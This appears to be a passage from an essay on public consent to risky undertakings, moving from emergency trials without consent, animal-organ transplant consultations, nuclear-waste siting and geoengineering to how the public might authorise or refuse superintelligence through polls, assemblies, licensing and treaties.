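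The most disputed trial under this rule tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute that Northfield Laboratories made from human haemoglobin. Ambulances usually stock saline, which replaces lost fluid but can't carry oxygen as blood does. Ambulance crews gave injured patients either saline or PolyHeme at random, and few critics objected to that. But patients in the PolyHeme group kept receiving it in hospital, instead of blood, for up to 12 hours. Staff tried to get consent at that point, but if they couldn't, the experiment continued. The median journey to hospital took 26 minutes, so most of the experiment could take place where blood was available.

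Grassley (2006), who chaired the US Senate's finance committee, wrote to the FDA asking officials to answer the objections of three bioethicists, Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson. The bioethicists supported the ambulance part of the trial but argued that once a patient reached a hospital with blood in stock, a satisfactory treatment was available and the exception no longer applied. They also wondered whether the 12-hour phase was meant to imitate the situation of wounded soldiers far from a field hospital. If it was, injured civilians were bearing a risk for other people's benefit.

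The dispute was largely about the meaning of "unsatisfactory". Stonecipher's *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research* (2007) explains that FDA guidance from 1998 let researchers call a treatment unsatisfactory if nobody knew whether the new one was better. Blood works in about three-quarters of cases of severe blood loss, so it could be improved on. But so could almost every treatment, and on this reading researchers could test a great many drugs on unconscious people. In a statement reported by Medical Device Daily, Northfield defended its safeguards, saying that an independent committee had reviewed results from the first 500 patients and found no reason to change the trial.

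BioEdge's *TRAUMA TRIALS STIR CONTROVERSY* reports that people in the trial areas could opt out only by wearing a blue wristband. To refuse, a healthy person had to hear about the trial, decide against it and then wear the band every day in case of an accident. Ethics committees could refuse much more effectively. Several objected to the trial's hospital phase and withheld approval, which kept the trial out of their own institutions. But Kipnis and his colleagues could not confirm that anyone had passed these objections on to the other committees, and the trial went ahead elsewhere.

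The PolyHeme trial enrolled 714 patients. Within 30 days, 13.4% of the PolyHeme group and 9.6% of the other patients had died, a difference that could have been due to chance. Chemistry World's *Regulator ruling on artificial blood products causes companies to haemorrhage cash* reports that the FDA rejected the product in 2009 because it appeared to put patients at higher risk of serious complications, and that its maker, Northfield, closed down.

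Consultation seldom reaches the people who end up in a trial. In *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020) interviewed 93 patients and relatives from a later trial, in which helicopter crews gave plasma to injured people. None had heard of the trial through the consultation or known they could ask for an opt-out bracelet. When told about the bracelets, 8.6% said they would have opted out. If that share held for all 501 patients in the trial, about 43 of them would have opted out if they had known they could.

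Most of the others were content, and 90.3% were glad of the enrolment. But many former patients and relatives could not be reached or declined to talk, and they may have been less happy. Approval of enrolment without consent also fell from 88.2% to 79.6% when the interviewer asked people to imagine that plasma had not helped. About 80% agreed that doctors who do research care only about what is best for each patient, a mistake similar to the one Mark made about his cancer trial.

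Surveys held before trials begin have a different weakness, which is that an organiser can raise the approval figure by choosing which question to ask. In *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019) collected surveys of 42,448 people for 27 trials. When asked whether a trial could take place in their community, 86.5% of respondents approved, but 73.0% were willing to take part themselves and only 58.4% approved in principle of enrolling people without consent.

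The surveys also underrepresented the people most likely to become patients. African Americans made up 29% of participants in such trials but 16% of survey respondents, and men made up 66% of participants but 43% of respondents. Approval was lower in surveys that included more of either group. The FDA has never set a level of approval that a trial must reach. *Community Consultation and Public Disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* reports that 92% of 789 people "agreed with or were indifferent to" going ahead with a recent trial of sedatives without consent. That figure counts indifferent people together with those who agreed, although under the ordinary rules of medicine an indifferent patient has not yet agreed.

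### Two national consultations on animal organs

Fritz Bach wanted the American public to decide whether animal transplants should go ahead, but the US government declined to ask them. In *Islet Xeno/transplantation and the risk of contagion*, Cheng describes two governments that did ask their publics, after scientists in their countries proposed treating patients with pig cells.

In 2001 an independent group consulted Canadians for the health ministry, mainly on whether Canada should proceed with xenotransplantation "and, if so, under what conditions". The group polled 1,519 people by telephone and held six regional forums, where 107 randomly invited people spent two and a half days hearing and questioning experts. People became more likely to oppose the transplants as they learned about them. The group advised the government not to proceed for the time being. The government never announced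 a formal ban, but more than a decade later no trial had taken place.

James Wright, a xenotransplantation researcher, thought the organisers had misread the vote. At the forums, 46% of participants said yes with conditions, 19% said not now but possibly later, and 35% said no. The organisers counted the middle group as opponents, which made 54% against. Wright counted them as supporters of a possible future treatment, which made 65% in favour. The majority therefore depended on how the middle group, about 20 people, was classified.

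For the purposes of consent, the organisers were right. A patient who tells her surgeon "not this year" has refused this year's operation. Wright's complaint about disclosure was stronger. Canada had already drafted safety standards for these trials, but the organisers did not explain them to the participants, many of whom were worried about the lack of rules. Some of the 20 might have voted differently if they had seen the draft.

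Australia's inquiry began after officials intervened to stop a small study in Sydney that a local ethics committee had approved. A working party of the National Health and Medical Research Council held two rounds of public meetings, in 2002 and 2004, and received 97 written submissions in the first round and 343 in the second. The working party's first chairman compared the process to the public "signing a communal consent form". But the working party asked only how Australia should proceed, not whether it should, and most people who responded in the first round said they were opposed even though they hadn't been asked.

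The working party recommended halting trials of whole animal organs for five years and cautiously allowing trials of animal cells. The council instead banned both for five years, because of the risk of infection and the early state of the science. In December 2009 it followed the advice of an expert workshop and ended the ban. It did not consult the public again, although the working party had said that any review must include public consultation. The council had never adopted the working party's report, so it was not bound by that requirement.

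Two Australian polls from 2004 show how much people's answers depend on the role they answer in. In one, sponsored by the drug company Pfizer and a transplant organisation, 70% of 1,500 people said they would accept an animal organ in a life-or-death situation. In the other, sponsored by opponents of animal research, 31% of 1,200 people were against approving trials, and only 5% knew what xenotransplantation was. Respondents to the first poll had to imagine being the dying patient rather than the patient's neighbour, though far more of them would have been neighbours.

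### Towns that may refuse nuclear waste

Engineers largely know how to bury spent nuclear fuel. *The push to clear nuclear power's waste-disposal hurdle* (Owens, 2026) describes a Canadian design that seals it in copper-coated steel, surrounds it with clay and leaves it deep underground. Finding a place that will accept the waste is much harder. In 1987 the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. Nevada's governor formally objected in 2002, as the law allowed, and Congress overrode him. The repository still doesn't exist because most residents and officials continued to fight it (Daly and McDermott, 2026, *5 states offer to accept nuclear waste in exchange for help*).

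Consent-based siting reverses the order. The agency explains the project, invites communities to volunteer and lets them drop out. In Canada, 22 communities volunteered, and by 2024 only two areas were left, both in Ontario. In October 2024, the farming municipality of South Bruce held a referendum that would be binding if more than half the voters took part. About 69% did, and the proposal passed with 51.2%, a margin of 78 votes. In Ignace, a small town further north, 77% had voted in favour earlier that year. The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, whose traditional territory includes the northern site, then held its own vote and agreed to continue. The agency chose the northern site in November.

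Unlike the accident victims, these voters knew where the repository would go, had years to question the agency, and could read the agreements on payment, which offered South Bruce about C$418 million over more than a century. Either the town or the First Nation could have ruled the site out by voting no. Wabigoon Lake said it had agreed only to further study and would decide about the repository after its own review.

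The payments may be an undue influence, since a town losing jobs may find them hard to refuse. The agency's choice of whom to ask was also controversial. Eagle Lake First Nation went to court because the agency had not treated it as a host, and people along the waste's transport route had no vote. They face less risk than people living beside the site, but they also receive less of the money.

Britain also wants a willing community to host its nuclear waste repository. Cooper (2026) reports in *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* that the government must hold a "test of public support" before it can build. Lincolnshire's county council has withdrawn, leaving parts of west Cumbria as the only areas under consideration. Cumbria's county council ended an earlier search in 2013 by voting no. The councils that replaced it can also refuse, but refusing is harder for the last candidate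 than for one of several. Most of Britain's high-level waste is already stored at Sellafield, on the Cumbrian coast, and will stay there until a community accepts a repository.

In July 2026, the governors of five US states offered to take nuclear waste in return for federal help with building a nuclear industry. Natter (2026) notes in *Nuclear Waste Could Be Headed to Five States in New US Plan* that the agreements are not binding. West Virginia residents learned from a newspaper that their officials had proposed a site near Harpers Ferry. According to nuclear-news' *State officials offered to store nuclear waste. Then residents found out* (2026), the governor dismissed the story as "fake news", then withdrew the state within days. Residents had no formal veto, but they could vote the governor out of office.

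World Nuclear News' *US poll finds support for deep geologic disposal* (2026) reports that more than 80% of Americans in a YouGov survey that August wanted the country to prioritize finding a permanent solution. That national support did not predict what would happen in West Virginia, because a person can sincerely want the country to have a repository and still refuse to live beside it. The FDA is stricter than the governors were, since it does not count informing elected officials about an emergency trial as consulting the community.

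### Consent to changing the climate

A town can refuse nuclear waste because the waste has to go in a particular place. Solar geoengineering would affect everyone at once and nobody could opt out, which makes it the closest case to superintelligence. The best-known proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would cool the planet but might also change rainfall. In 2009 a group of British academics drew up the Oxford Principles for geoengineering research. They wanted researchers to consult the people affected and ideally to obtain their prior informed consent, and they expected that spraying the particles would require global agreement.

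In *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong observed that people treated consent as a requirement for geoengineering, and rejected some schemes for lack of it, but rarely explained what they meant by it. Explicit and tacit consent both meet the same obstacles here as they do with AI. Requiring explicit consent would give everyone a veto, and living with geoengineering isn't tacit consent, because nobody can avoid its effects.

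A population can refuse an experiment without a vote. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of northern Europe, objected that nobody had consulted it and that the research could lead to dangerous uses. The project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had engaged with the Swedish public, and the launch company pulled out. Harvard gave up the project in 2024. The flight itself endangered hardly anyone, but the Saami objected to the programme it belonged to, much as someone might object to a harmless AI model because of what its maker plans to build next.

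Their refusal worked because Harvard had set up a committee and listened to it. In 2022, the American start-up Make Sunsets went to Mexico and launched balloons carrying sulphur dioxide without asking anyone. Mexico announced a ban the following January, and the company continued its launches in the United States.

People could safely withdraw their consent to geoengineering, but only in the early years. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so a government could try a small amount and stop. After decades of heavy use, a sudden halt would bring back the suppressed warming very quickly. With superintelligence, people might have to withdraw their consent before the system ran at all.

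### When a refusal counts

South Bruce could refuse because it had a list of voters, the waste could stay where it was, and the agency had promised not to build without a willing host. The people in the plasma trial had a right to refuse, but none of those interviewed knew about it. In Canada and Australia, the public had no formal right to refuse, but a national body heard the objections and had the power to stop the trials.

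No electoral roll exists for decisions about AI, and a vote of the world's adults would leave out some 2.4 billion people under 18. Parents give permission for children in medical research, but ethics committees limit the risk they may accept because the child hasn't chosen it. A vote of adults would need a similar limit on the risk they could accept for children. People not yet born could take part only through a representative. Wales has appointed a commissioner to speak for future generations, who can advise and criticise public bodies but can't block them. A commissioner for AI would need stronger powers to do for future people what a donor's own doctor does for the donor.

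Refusing superintelligence leaves most people with a tolerable alternative, which is life much as it is now, including existing AI systems, though it leaves the dying with much less. But a country that refuses on its own may not get this alternative, because a launch elsewhere would endanger its people just the same. Lincolnshire could keep out a nuclear waste repository, but Kenya can't keep out the risk from superintelligence by forbidding its own companies to build it.

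No one is bound by a worldwide answer either. Governments could stop the developers working in their countries, but those governments are accountable at most to their own citizens.

### What polls on AI have asked

Much of what is known about the public's view of AI comes from polls, and most of the detailed polls are American. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 US adults in June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey of more than 3,000 US adults that spring, 80% preferred keeping rules for safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, to developing it quickly with fewer rules. In October 2026 AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, reported that most US adults thought AI was developing too fast.

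The Future of Life Institute came closest to asking about permission in its 2025 poll of 2,000 US adults. It found 64% against building superhuman AI, which combines people who wanted to wait until it was proven safe with people who wanted it never to be built. Wright would probably object to combining them, but as in Canada, both groups were refusing the project for now.

Pew also surveyed more than 28,000 people in 25 countries in early 2025. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. This suggests that Americans are more worried than most. The survey left out about 170 countries. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers public support for limits on AI plausible in the United States and Britain but notes that data from most countries is sparse.

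None of these polls asked about the choice that Bostrom models. A person can be concerned about AI in daily life because of her job or her children's homework, and someone who thinks development is too fast may still want superintelligence in 30 years. The polls also didn't ask what risk of death people would accept for a chance of a much longer life.

Even a poll with better questions would not amount to permission. A woman who tells a pollster that she would accept an animal organ has not consented to surgery. She was told little, had a few seconds to think and had no reason to expect that anyone would act on her answer. She also answered only for herself. Pollsters choose a sample because it resembles the population, but the rest of the population has not authorised it to decide anything. The same limits apply to answers that go against the companies, so the 64% result does not amount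 to a ban on superintelligence.

Polls can test claims about what the public wants. If a developer argued that everyone would agree to a launch if asked, a well-designed global poll could show that this was false. It could also show which groups disagree with each other, such as the old and the young, before anyone designed a vote that let one group overrule the other.

A citizens' assembly gives people time to learn. Its organisers choose members by lot, let them question experts and ask them for recommendations. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss AI. The government was free to ignore their advice. The Canadian forums suggest that such a group might become more cautious as it learned more, though AI offers members larger personal benefits than pig organs did.

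### Procedures for deciding about AI

Several existing procedures could give the public more say over superintelligence. The table compares them as they usually work.

| Procedure | Whom it represents | What they would learn | How they could withdraw consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| National election | Adult voters in one country | Whatever candidates and the press raise | At the next election |
| Legislation | The same voters, through lawmakers | Evidence from hearings and any reports the law requires | By changing the law |
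| Treaty | Governments that sign | What inspectors and governments choose to share | Through their government, after a notice period |
| Citizens' assembly | A small random sample | Detailed evidence, with time to question experts | Only if someone reconvenes it |
| Licensing by a regulator | The public, through appointed officials | Officials see the developer's full safety case, the public usually a summary | The regulator suspends the licence |

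None of the forms of withdrawal in the last column works once a system has escaped human control, so they would all have to be used during development. That favours licensing, because a regulator can review each stage of development as an ethics committee reviews a trial. Elections every four or five years are too infrequent for a technology that changes in months, and voters choose candidates for many reasons besides AI.

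Licensing would also take the decision away from the people with the most to gain from it. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, recalls that when he worked on safety at OpenAI, the chief executive had the main say over whether a system was safe enough to deploy and could override the internal advisory group. He argues that anyone making a decision that could end in disaster should seek the broadest legitimate authority available and at least involve people with no money or power at stake. Regulators don't always meet that standard, because they depend on industry for expertise and some later go to work for it. Someone must also tell them how much risk to accept, which is a political question that a legislature or an assembly is better placed to answer.

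A law or a licence covers only one country, so covering the rest of the world would require a treaty. Finke considers one that limits the computing power used to train AI, with the NATO countries and China as signatories. These countries have about 2.4 billion people, roughly 30% of the world's population. He expects the signatories to press other states to join, but they would set the first terms without those states. Many governments in the negotiations would also have a weak claim to speak for their people, since about 70% of people live under governments that the V-Dem Institute in Sweden classifies as autocracies.

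A state that withdraws from a treaty limiting AI regains the freedom to expose everyone else to the risk, whereas a patient who withdraws from a medical trial ends her own exposure. Finke still recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, because states might otherwise refuse to sign the agreement or might break it. He suggests four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. This is a sensible way to keep governments in the agreement, but it gives the public very little time to object.

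He also found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed states conditions for ending the whole agreement. For AI, he proposes a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Australia's experience suggests that the treaty itself should also specify whom the organisation must consult before it lifts the limits, because a promise made there in an unadopted report did not bind anyone.

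In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed another kind of agreed limit. The Next Web reported that, under their proposal, AI companies would set ceilings on how far their systems could exceed human ability and raise each ceiling only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested measuring a system's ability by how well it predicts text. A few days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on this measure, but warned that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

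Under this proposal, only the companies' agreement counts. They may well slow down together when none would do so alone, and that could make everyone safer. This would resemble the heart surgeons' moratorium, but improve on it by settling the conditions for resuming beforehand. But patients had no vote in that moratorium, and the public would have no vote on where the ceilings stand, what counts as an adequate safeguard or whether to go beyond human ability at all. A legislature could change this by writing the ceilings into law and giving an independent regulator the power to refuse an increase. The companies would then need permission from a body that voters in at least one country could replace.
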